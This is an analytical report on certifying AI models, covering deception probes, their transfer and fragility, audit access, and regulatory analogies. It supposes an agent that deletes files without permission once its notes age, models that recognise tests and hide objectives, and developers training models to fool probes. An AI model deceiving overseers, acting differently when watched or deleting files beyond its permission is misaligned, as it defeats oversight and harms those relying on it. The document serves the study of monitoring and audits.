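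Even if probes passed those three tests, equal scores would not show that two models are equally risky. Two models could have probes with the same AUROC that each catch 95 per cent of deceptive answers, while one model deceives in one answer in 100 and the other in one in 100,000. In a million answers, the first probe would miss about 500 deceptive answers and the second would miss fewer than one on average. The probe score measures how well somebody can monitor the model, so a regulator would also need to know how often the model deceives.

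### Moving a probe to another model

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, partly solve the problem of coordinates. They give every model the same few hundred reference texts, called anchors. For a new text, they combine the activations from all layers into one list and measure the angle between that list and the list for each anchor. The probe uses these angles instead of the activations. Reordering a model's neurons does not change the angles, and models of different sizes all produce one angle per anchor.

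An ordinary probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B performed at chance when moved to Mistral-7B, even though the two models have the same width and number of layers, while the version based on angles still worked. Across three kinds of task, the transferred angle-based probes kept between 85 and 99 per cent of the AUROC above chance achieved by probes trained on the new model. On a set of exam questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for the larger model's own probe. An evaluator could therefore save compute by developing some probes on a small model.

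Results were less consistent for families of models that had played no part in developing the probes.

| What the probe predicts (AUROC) | Original group of models | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option in a quiz | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails prompts | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
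| Correct solution to a maths problem | 0.780 | – | – | 0.524 |

The BeaverTails figures are imprecise because the newer models gave very few unsafe answers. The failure on mathematics is clearer. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached about 0.785, so the information was present but the transferred probe failed to detect it. The method is attractive mainly because it needs no labelled examples from the new model, but without them an evaluator would not discover that the probe had failed. A regulator who wanted to compare two companies' models with one probe would still have to validate it on both.

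Other studies find partial transfer. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes between two small models, and they worked on most datasets except those about programming code and language. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe works across model families, but that the result is more fragile after controlling for prompt length. If deceptive prompts are usually longer, a probe can appear to detect deception in a new model by detecting length.

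Transfer is easier between a model and its direct successors. Tsatsos applied the base models' probes, unchanged, to their distilled and chat versions. Changes in AUROC on XSTest ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, despite the rotations of up to 35 degrees. The angle of rotation did not predict the loss in AUROC, so testing an old probe on the new model is the only reliable way to find out whether it still works.

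### What survives in deployments A, B and C

In deployment A's chat service, the filter does not alter the model's activations on text it lets through. A probe the developer validated on the bare model should still work if the system prompt and the users' questions resemble those in the validation data. Bakker and Louizos found that shortening the instructions in quiz prompts changed the AUROC of their transferred probes by only about one point, but had a larger effect on probes trained and used on the same model. A system prompt of several pages is a bigger change, and the developer would need to test its effect on the probe.

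The agent in deployment B is the hardest case, because its notes and tool outputs differ greatly from the short prompts in most probe datasets. Bakker and Louizos leave long texts and extended conversations to future work. False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If a probe checks each of an agent's 1,000 steps and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, an entirely honest run produces about ten alarms. The operator would have to raise the threshold, and a probe that caught 95 per cent of deception before the change may then catch far less.

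Existing probes may still work on deployment C despite its altered weights. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that rounding the weights leaves probes largely intact as long as it preserves the model's function. Fine-tuning, however, often makes a probe unreliable, even when it changes only a few weights. In most such cases the activations still contain the information, but along a different direction from the one the probe reads. Realigning the activations can sometimes repair the probe without new labels. The paper recommends revalidating probes by default after any further training, because the failure goes unnoticed until someone measures it. A customer who fine-tunes deployment C on private data would have to make that measurement, since the developer has no access to the copy's activations.

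## Whether structural evidence should decide certification

A probe that needs revalidating after every round of training is an awkward basis for a certificate. A certifying body might still have to require such a probe if no other evidence could support what the certificate states. Some researchers think this is true of claims about hidden objectives. Others would certify particular uses of a model without waiting to understand its internals. A certifying body could also issue certificates that cover less.

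### Requiring structural evidence for absence claims

Seth and Sankarapu argue for structural evidence in four steps:

1. Laws and codes on extreme risk ask for assurances that make sense only if a model has no hidden objective and does not deceive its operators.
2. A model that hides such a property during testing leaves the same record as one that lacks it.
3. Internal measurements can sometimes tell the two apart.
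4. A regulator who wants these assurances substantiated therefore needs internal measurements as well as tests.

The third step is the weakest. Its main support comes from deception probes and auditing games in which researchers arranged the deception themselves. Seth and Sankarapu also cite a study of reasoning models in which internal signs of an intention to refuse, measured with a probe, dropped sharply just before the model answered. The drop helps explain why the model gave a harmful answer, but an evaluator who saw that answer would already know the model had failed.

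Seth and Sankarapu call interpretability "necessary but not yet sufficient" and propose only a voluntary pilot. They would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, any of three things happened:

- Evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence.
- Pilots showed that probes, patching and before/after comparisons were no better than good behavioural tests at exposing sophisticated misalignment.
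- Oversight bodies accepted documentation of a developer's process as sufficient for claims about catastrophic risk.

The last condition is a poor test because a regulator can accept weak evidence. The first is hard to observe because nobody can count the hidden objectives that evaluators missed. Experiments with planted objectives, such as AuditBench, avoid that problem.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar view earlier in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He argues that anyone checking a finished model for deception may face a capable adversary trying to escape detection, while a developer who prevents deception from arising doesn't necessarily face one. He would therefore evaluate how well the developer understands what model it got and why, with stricter requirements for more capable models. He also worries that if passing a behavioural audit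 came to mean "safe", developers would have little reason to do more.

Hubinger applies this argument to alignment but expects behavioural tests to work for capabilities, a distinction he returns to in *When can we trust model evaluations?*. To test a capability, a developer can fine-tune a model on the task, which penalises it for performing badly. A deceptive model that behaves well already scores well, so training does not expose it.

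His proposal does not require mechanistic interpretability, because any method that produced real understanding would count. The difficulty is to test for understanding, and he finds faults in three candidates:

- **Causal scrubbing** replaces the activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behaviour survives. An explanation that calls the whole model relevant passes trivially.
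- **Auditing games** measure how good the tools are, rather than how well a developer understands a particular model.
- **Predicting behaviour in new settings** may require no understanding. A developer could train a similar model and watch what it does.

In comments on the post, Hubinger suggests that developers might instead have to explain every failure after it happens, which works only if the failures are survivable. Seth and Sankarapu's version is easier to turn into a requirement because it names three methods, but it could become outdated if better ones appear.

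### Certifying a use instead

In *The Open Box Fallacy*, Konrad and colleagues agree that internal evidence is valuable. The fallacy, in their view, is to make it the decisive condition for deployment. Their argument has these premises:

1. A model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks.
2. Permission should therefore attach to a specific use with a named organisation responsible for it.
3. Societies already let experts do dangerous work without understanding how they think. A hospital lets a surgeon operate because of her exams, supervised practice, results and liability, and nobody inspects her brain.
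4. Knowing how a model works doesn't establish that anyone is monitoring it, can be held responsible or can withdraw it.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex managerial problem correctly. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, reports an open-weight model with an accuracy of 0.927 across all workflows but only 0.319 on reconciling financial statements. The other three models scored between 0.917 and 0.986 on reconciliation, so a buyer could not have predicted the weakness from the overall scores.

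A model's uneven ability is a reason to reject any certificate that covers all its uses, whatever evidence supports the certificate. It does not favour behavioural evidence over structural evidence, because an evaluator can validate a probe for a single use just as she can run a test for one.

The comparison with surgeons is less convincing. Konrad and colleagues say they are comparing institutions, not claiming that AI resembles a human expert. But those institutions rely on much shared knowledge about people. A surgeon fears losing her licence, and examiners have a fair idea of how someone who operates well under supervision will behave alone. A certifying body knows much less about how an agent's good behaviour carries over to unsupervised work, and the threat of losing its certificate may not deter the agent.

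### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues propose a measure called Verification Coverage. For a deployment *d*, an assessor gives each of six components a value *vᵢ*(*d*) of 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six, min *vᵢ*(*d*), so a single 0 is enough to withhold authorisation. An overall score of 1 only permits an institution to consider the deployment.

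Suppose a developer offers deployment A to answer the public's general medical questions, and an insurer uses deployment B to manage files and correspondence. The two might score as follows, based on invented facts about each.

| Component | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage: real use stays within the authorised scope | 1: logs show 97 per cent of questions within scope | 0: staff give the agent any task they like |
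| Verifier strength: someone can check the outputs | 1: doctors check a random sample | 1: staff can check logs of every deletion and message |
| Monitoring: the operator detects failures and drift | 1: statistically planned weekly checks | 1: daily counts of unauthorised actions |
| Accountability: a named party is responsible | 1: the developer | 1: the insurer |
| Contestability: affected people can get reasons and appeal | 0: users can complain, but nobody replies | 1: policyholders can appeal |
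| Revocation: triggers and procedures for withdrawal exist | 1: a manager must act at a set failure rate | 0: no trigger |
| **Lowest component** | **0** | **0** |

Neither deployment qualifies, and the full profile shows what each operator has to fix. An equally weighted average would give A 0.83 and B 0.67, which might look respectable. Konrad and colleagues allow such an average only alongside the profile.

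The yes-or-no scoring hides some judgements. Konrad and colleagues suggest measuring domain coverage by the share of queries within the declared scope, but they do not say how large the share must be. When they apply the components to five existing regimes, they use high, medium and low instead. Every regime gets at least one low, so none would meet the standard if "low" counted as zero. In medicine the weak component is monitoring. They cite a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study for surveillance after release.

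Now suppose the insurer limits deployment B to an agreed list of tasks and adds a trigger for shutting it down. Deployment B would then score 1 on all six components, but so would an agent with the unsafe policy described earlier, which starts deleting files without permission once its notes are more than 30 days old. Monitoring would reveal the deletions after they began, and the insurer could then stop the agent. This may be enough if the insurer has backups, but not if the agent's first hostile act does irreversible harm.

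Konrad and colleagues concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that it is necessary wherever it provides the only reliable signal. They object that understanding a model does not give control over it, citing the 53-point gap between what a clinical model represented and what it told users. This objection misses part of the worry, because a certifying body that finds a hidden objective can refuse the certificate without having to repair the model.

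None of the six components requires anyone to look for a hidden objective. Under a stricter reading, verifier strength would be zero whenever nobody can check for one, and the agent could then only advise a responsible person. Konrad and colleagues draw this conclusion for fields where nobody can check the outputs, but verifier strength as written does not cover objectives.

### Narrowing the claim

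If tests cannot establish an absence claim and internal measurements are not yet dependable enough, a regulator can stop asking for the claim. Seth and Sankarapu recommend this if their pilot fails. They would prefer that governments reduce what developers must substantiate rather than standardise weak evidence for an ambitious claim.

For deployment B, the insurer could replace "the agent has no hidden objective" with "the agent cannot delete a file without an employee's approval". This claim is about the controls around the agent, and testers can check it by acting as a hostile agent and trying to bypass them. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish such evidence from evidence about the model. If the controls hold, they limit the harm whatever the model's objective.

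*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that we stop relying on benchmark scores altogether. High-risk applications would need human oversight and audits of real outputs, while lower-risk ones would need warnings and disclaimers. The plan is simple enough to adopt now, but it depends on people paying attention. The paper calls for research into how to keep reviewers from approving outputs without scrutiny, which would be harder with an agent that takes thousands of steps a day.

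Narrowing the certificate makes it more accurate but doesn't make the agent safer. Somebody still has to decide whether to allow deployment B without knowing what objectives the agent might be pursuing. The certificate should therefore state that nobody has established that the agent has no hidden objectives, since a buyer could otherwise take the omission as evidence that it has none.

### Emissions rules and defeat devices

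Car regulators have long dealt with machines that can behave differently during a test. A vehicle's computer may adjust its emission controls according to speed, temperature or gear. US regulations call any design element that does this an auxiliary emission control device. They define a defeat device as an auxiliary device that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that can reasonably be expected (eCFR, *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*).

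Regulators combine tests with disclosure of the design:

- Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a manufacturer applying for certification must describe every auxiliary device in detail and justify any that weakens the controls. The regulator can reject the justification and refuse the application.
- For designs under investigation, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle contains no strategy that unnecessarily makes the controls less effective than in the official tests.
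- The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) extends the explanation to computer algorithms and design strategies for operation both during and outside the tests.
- The regulator may also test heavy-duty vehicles in conditions expected in normal use, according to a reprint of the rule by the J. J. Keller Compliance Network (2024).

The second rule requires the manufacturer to supply evidence for a claim that something is absent. This is a precedent for Seth and Sankarapu's position, although disclosure did not stop Volkswagen from cheating. In 2015 the company admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. Road measurements had helped expose the difference, so the regulator needed independent tests as well as the manufacturer's account.

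Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software, so an inspector with the code could in principle find the instructions that recognised a test. A language model's weights are learned in training, and its developer may not know whether they include a way of recognising tests. The rule would transfer more easily to the ordinary software around a model, because a developer could list every filter, routing rule and effort setting that changes the service, and justify any that might behave differently for a tester and a customer.

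Inspectors would also have to confirm that this software and model were the ones in use, which outsiders generally cannot do. *Silent Updates* (2026) found this problem across nine AI providers and proposes rules for when a change after release should trigger disclosure.

### Coverage in aircraft software and in neural networks

Engineers who certify the most critical aircraft software also examine its structure, using a measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose a program lets a device operate only if the wheels are on the ground and the speed is low. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. These show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercised the program, so full coverage does not prove that the program is correct.

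Researchers adapted the idea to neural networks, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates several versions, including one based on MC/DC. The simplest is **neuron coverage**, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test input. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a network of six neurons. Four are active above *t* = 0, so coverage is 4/6, or 67 per cent. Only one is active above *t* = 0.75, so coverage for the same network and input is 17 per cent.

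Harel-Canada and colleagues then examined whether tests with higher coverage were better. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks that recognised digits or objects, or steered a car. They counted a defect when a slightly altered image made the network err. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the number of defects found in only two of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

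The defects were all of one kind. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as a target, but they do not call it useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites another team that retrained networks on images chosen to raise coverage and found that the networks' quality did not rise with it.

Neural Coverage (NLC), a more sophisticated metric, has different faults. It measures how widely neurons' activations vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding good tests can lower NLC. For example, if two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

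The metric's designers avoided such falls by ignoring inputs that did not raise the score, but this made the score depend on the order of the inputs. In this example the score is 62.5 if the smaller activations come first and 100 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest.

When tests never run a branch of an ordinary program, the instructions in it are untested. An inactive neuron has no such clear meaning, because a concept may involve many neurons and a neuron may be involved in many concepts. A certifying body that had adapted aviation's code coverage requirement to neurons would have rewarded developers for increasing neuron coverage, which has little connection to faults. Proposed metrics for language models need to be checked against real failures before anyone requires them.

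### Medicines and crash tests

Medicine offers some support for Konrad and colleagues. Doctors prescribe lithium for mania, although nobody fully knows how it works, because trials showed that patients improved. Patients, unlike the drug, can recognise a trial, so researchers give some of them a placebo and don't tell them which treatment they are getting. But evaluators have no equally dependable way to keep a model from knowing that it is being tested.

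Probe scores closely resemble what medicine calls a **surrogate endpoint**, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, the surrogate in this case, believing this would prevent deaths. A large American trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, found that patients taking two of these drugs died more often than those taking a placebo. A probe for deception likewise needs evidence that models with better scores deceive less in use, and a plausible account of the mechanism can't replace that evidence.

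Crash tests are closer to behavioural benchmarks, and they work well. Stanovsky and colleagues explain that engineers can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand a slower one, because they know how speed, acceleration and construction affect the result. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models. To show the consequence, the researchers wrote 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark in 20 ways each, changing details such as capital letters or the wording of the instructions, and collected 35,200 answers from 11 models. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5 per cent between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20 per cent.

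A spread of 5 per cent is about eight requests out of 160, and an evaluator could reduce the problem by averaging over many wordings. But averaging would not give evaluators a theory like the one that lets engineers extrapolate from one speed to another. Seth and Sankarapu make a similar point about aviation and medical devices, where physics or chemistry limits how a product can fail.

The decisive evidence in a crash test is still behavioural, and knowledge of the car's structure justifies applying the result beyond the test. Internal measurements could do the same for AI by supporting particular bridge assumptions. For deployment B, a patching experiment might show that signs of being tested do not affect whether the agent asks before deleting a file. The behavioural result would then deserve more trust, although the experiment would cover only the signs the evaluator thought to change.

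### An appearance of rigour

Structural reports could make certification worse by making weak conclusions look scientific. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) warns that unreliable methods give people a false sense of security about how a model reasons. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) presents a method for checking AI-generated explanations, but cautions that even its "verified" label does not guarantee that an explanation is correct overall. It adds that users may relax their oversight when an explanation looks authoritative. Yoo's auditor shows how this could happen in an audit, since it cited internal evidence from the wrong passage almost as readily as from the right one.

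Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that a probe can give the same result every time without detecting anything that matters for safety, and that a developer could train a model to produce activations that satisfy the probe. They reply that no single method should decide the matter. A probe, a patching result and a comparison of the model before and after training should all agree, which makes it harder to game any one of them.

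Agreement between methods helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose three methods would each wrongly pass an unsafe model 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three pass it in one case in 1,000 (0.1³). If half of each method's errors come from a flaw that all three share, they pass it together in about one case in 20. An evaluator could introduce such a flaw by using the same labelled examples for every method. In Kumar's experiments the labels often marked an instruction to lie rather than an actual lie, so three methods that relied on those labels could agree and all be wrong.

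The before/after comparison may also add less than it seems to. Seth and Sankarapu would accept any positive change after safety training. Tsatsos found small improvements in probes that relied mostly on information already present in the base models. A developer could therefore meet this requirement without showing that safety training had created the mechanism.

Combining internal evidence with behavioural tests gives more independence than combining three internal methods. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl similarly recommend combining test coverage measures that depend on a network's structure with measures that do not, to give more assurance.

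A certifying body could also decide in advance what a structural result can change. For deployment B, a credible internal sign of a hidden objective could suspend the application and lead to further tests, but a clean result could never excuse a failed or missing behavioural test. Developers would then gain little from a report that merely looked rigorous. False alarms would delay some honest agents, and the certifying body would have to limit how long developers wait for the further tests.

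## What stands in the way of a standard structural report

Even if structural evidence can only trigger further tests, a certifying body needs reports that a second laboratory could reproduce and that mean the same thing for different developers. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot for such reports with six elements, described in enough detail for two independent laboratories to carry out. They do not report having run it.

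| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The model reliably does X in context C", where a verifier can decide X on test cases it controls |
| Evidence | A linear probe, an activation-patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training |
| Floors | Probe AUROC of at least 0.95; an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations from ablation (switching off part of the model); a positive before/after difference |
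| Reproduction | The verifier repeats each analysis in a secure enclave |
| Computing budget | Both sides fix it in advance, for example at one day on one H100, an AI chip from Nvidia |
| Publication | The verifier publishes a report whether or not it could reproduce the evidence |

### A claim that a verifier can decide

Seth and Sankarapu's example is a model that refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. A verifier can send the model a secret set of requests and count the refusals. But the same rule excludes claims about hidden objectives, which made structural evidence attractive in the first place, because no set of prompts would let a verifier decide whether a model has one. The pilot would therefore collect internal evidence about a property that behavioural tests already measure fairly well.

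This is a sensible place to start, since the refusals give the verifier something to check the internal methods against. A later pilot could use models with planted objectives, such as those in AuditBench. A verifier could then check a claim like "This method finds the planted objective in at least 45 of 56 models", because the researchers know what they planted. However, that claim is about the method rather than the model that needs a certificate. A report would also have to replace "reliably" with a rate, such as at most one failure in 1,000 requests.

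### Test data for the probe

The pilot lets each verifier choose its own test cases, and that choice can change the result substantially. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a system prompt told the model to lie about whether simple statements were true. With all the training data and the fullest access, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but only 0.67 on other kinds of lie.

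The probes did worst on lies in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on these, no better than chance. One verifier could therefore pass a probe easily at a floor of 0.95 while another failed it.

The examples came from Liars' Bench, a public collection that could be the starting point for a shared test. Verifiers would have to collect new lies from each model rather than reuse its transcripts, because a wrong answer in the training examples counts as a lie only if the model otherwise answers correctly. A standard would therefore need to specify the procedure for producing the examples and the kinds of lie to include, and keep some scenarios secret so that developers could not train on them.

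### What the floors mean

The 0.95 floor is based on the range of 0.96 to 0.999 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for deception probes on a single model. Nobody has shown that this floor corresponds to an acceptable level of risk.

Suppose the probe's scores for honest and deceptive answers each follow a normal curve with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.95 then means the two averages are √2 × 1.645 = 2.33 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of honest answers also lies 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average, so it catches only half the deceptive answers. Goldowsky-Dill's probes caught 95 to 99 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. A probe could pass the floor and still miss at least ten times as many deceptive answers as those probes did.

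The rule also needs a sample size. With 100 answers of each kind, an AUROC near 0.95 has a margin of error of about 0.03. A standard would have to specify whether the floor applies to the estimate or to the lower end of its confidence interval.

The ablation floor is harder to interpret because it is measured in standard deviations of the refusal rate, and the rule does not specify which refusal rates to compare. If the standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points across repeated runs, a drop of 0.6 points is enough to pass. If it is 10 points across different kinds of request, the drop has to be 15 points.

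Ablation, like patching, can miss a mechanism that has a backup, so this floor could also favour the weaker of two models. A model whose refusals all depend on one small component would pass easily, while one with two independent mechanisms for refusing could fail even though it is harder to break.

Seth and Sankarapu want the verifier or an independent body to set the floors before the evaluation. The developer and verifier could then agree to raise the floors but not lower them. The independent body would still need a basis for its numbers. It could apply all three methods to models with known faults, measure how often faulty models pass at each possible floor, and choose the floors accordingly.

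### Training a model to pass

Seth and Sankarapu warn that developers will have an incentive to optimise for any published floor. A developer could satisfy the probe by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the model for separating harmful from harmless requests in its activations, even if later layers did not use the difference.

Activation patching should expose this trick, but a developer could also train the model to have a localised mechanism that passes the patching test without making the model safer in use. To find out how hard this is, a certifying body could pay a separate team to build an unsafe model that passes all three floors. If the team succeeded in a week, the report format would deserve little trust. The certifying body could also require developers to disclose whether they used probes in training.

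### Secure enclaves and the largest models

A **secure enclave**, or trusted execution environment, is protected hardware that hides data even from the computer's operator and lets others verify which program it ran. In the pilot, the weights and training data stay inside the enclave. The verifier runs the developer's published code there and logs any departure from that code. This keeps the model secret, but the verifier may reproduce any mistake in the developer's method.

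Seth and Sankarapu consider enclaves ready for probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They do not think current enclaves can run models with 405 billion weights or more without prohibitive overhead. Part of the difficulty is that larger models need more memory and so more chips, and the enclave has to protect the data as it moves between chips. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs at least two H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes and needs at least 11.

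Practical experience with enclaves is also limited. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of H100 enclaves involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. Enclaves are therefore least suited, for now, to the models that regulators worry about most.

For larger models, the verifier could work at the developer's offices or send code for the developer to run. Either arrangement keeps the weights on the developer's servers, but the developer might be able to watch the tests and prepare for the next audit. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent this. They point to company mergers, in which a separate "clean team" examines confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest.

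The before/after comparison is a problem even for a smaller model, because it requires the base model's weights. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that developers have competitive reasons not to give anyone access to them.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al.) notes that the probabilities a model assigns to tokens can reveal the width of its layers. Access to activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who works for several developers might also accidentally pass know-how between them. The paper recommends confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, and interfaces that permit some internal analysis without giving the evaluator the weights.

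A structural report can create a security problem. If a patching result locates the components responsible for refusals, an attacker can learn from it which components to disable. The customer who runs deployment C has the weights and could do this immediately. The verifier could publish the size of the effect and keep the location confidential, but then other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment.

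### Matching the report to the model in use

An enclave can record a **hash** of the model's file, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer's submission under Article 55 of the EU AI Act could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit, listing this hash, the probe's AUROC and the ablation effect.

The customer who runs deployment C could compute the hash of the compressed copy, but it would not match the original's because rounding changes the weights. The developer would have to submit the compressed copy for audit as well. Users of deployments A and B cannot see the weights at all. They would need either proof from the developer's servers of which file is running, or an auditor to compare the service's outputs with those of the audited model. Brundage and colleagues recommend developing statistical signatures for this comparison.

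Even a correct match may not last long. The EU Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change substantially in that time, before its release. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when a key assumption fails, but concede that there is no consensus yet on which changes to a model are large enough to trigger this.

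Once a verifier has working code for the three analyses, repeating them after an update should take less time than the first audit. The verifier would still need new labelled answers from the updated model, so a developer that updates its model every week could outpace even a 72-hour audit.

### How much access an audit needs

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code.

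| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, versions without safety training or filters | Basic facts about training and deployment, with some detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also deployment settings and evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
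| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Also details of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Seth and Sankarapu's pilot needs AL3, because AL2 does not include activations. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators had not tried white-box access on any closed model as of January 2026. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is less time than even the lowest level calls for.

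More limited access might be enough for some purposes. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: how much of the target model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters it had. They call the parameter count "compute", although it measures the auditor's size rather than chip time.

| Audit task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data or a larger auditor |
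|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | Average error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | A larger auditor reduces the error by 0.02 to 0.10; more queries reduce it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor is large enough |
| Detect when a developer substitutes the classifier's response to a different input | AUROC starts at 0.50 with predictions alone; the raw score adds 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05 | More queries help up to about 100 per model; a larger auditor rarely helps |
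| Detect lies by a language model | The last hidden layer adds 0.13 to the AUROC on average; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them; a larger auditor adds at most 0.035 |

These results suggest that when an auditor is estimating a difference between groups, a developer could refuse access to activations and offer more queries instead. For detecting lies, more transcripts did not fully replace this access. Auditors had an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and access to one hidden layer.

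A developer might therefore give a probe most of the benefit by sharing only the last layer's activations, which reveals much less than AL3 requires. Activation patching would still need wider access. The right amount of access also depends on the model. The auditor scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral from the text of replies alone, and it kept improving on Mistral as it was given more layers. More layers or more data sometimes made the auditor worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

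The first two tasks used small classifiers with five inputs, so they are weak evidence about large language models. The second task is still relevant to certification because it shows how a developer could cheat. An auditor who saw only the predictions could not tell real responses from substituted ones.

### Computing budgets and audit costs

A fixed computing budget stops a developer from demanding endless extra work and a verifier from running tests until one fails. One day on an H100 chip is ample for a probe. If the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day. A model with 70 billion weights uses about two operations per weight to process a token, so the budget covers roughly 250 million tokens, or 500,000 prompts of 500 tokens.

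Patching can use up the budget quickly. If the model has 80 layers, testing every layer at every token of a 500-token prompt takes 80 × 500 = 40,000 runs for each pair of prompts, so the budget would cover only about 12 pairs. The verifier can save computation by testing only the components that the developer has named, but is then less likely to find anything the developer missed. A better rule might reserve part of the budget for experiments that the verifier chooses and registers in advance.

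Staff time and access are likely to cost far more than one chip for a day. Brundage and colleagues define four **AI Assurance Levels** (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. They also estimate the costs, with what they call very high uncertainty.

| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
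| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box, internal documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box, with authority to examine any concern | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access, with checks designed to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Auditors at AAL-1 rely heavily on the developer's statements. Auditors at AAL-2 would use some internal access to look for deliberate underperformance, but comprehensive interpretability research appears only at AAL-3. The dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, so their near-term proposals would not produce the full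 structural evidence the pilot requires.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Some evaluators are now getting closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as intermediate model versions, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs.

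- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
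- **Goodfire** will analyse models' internals during training.

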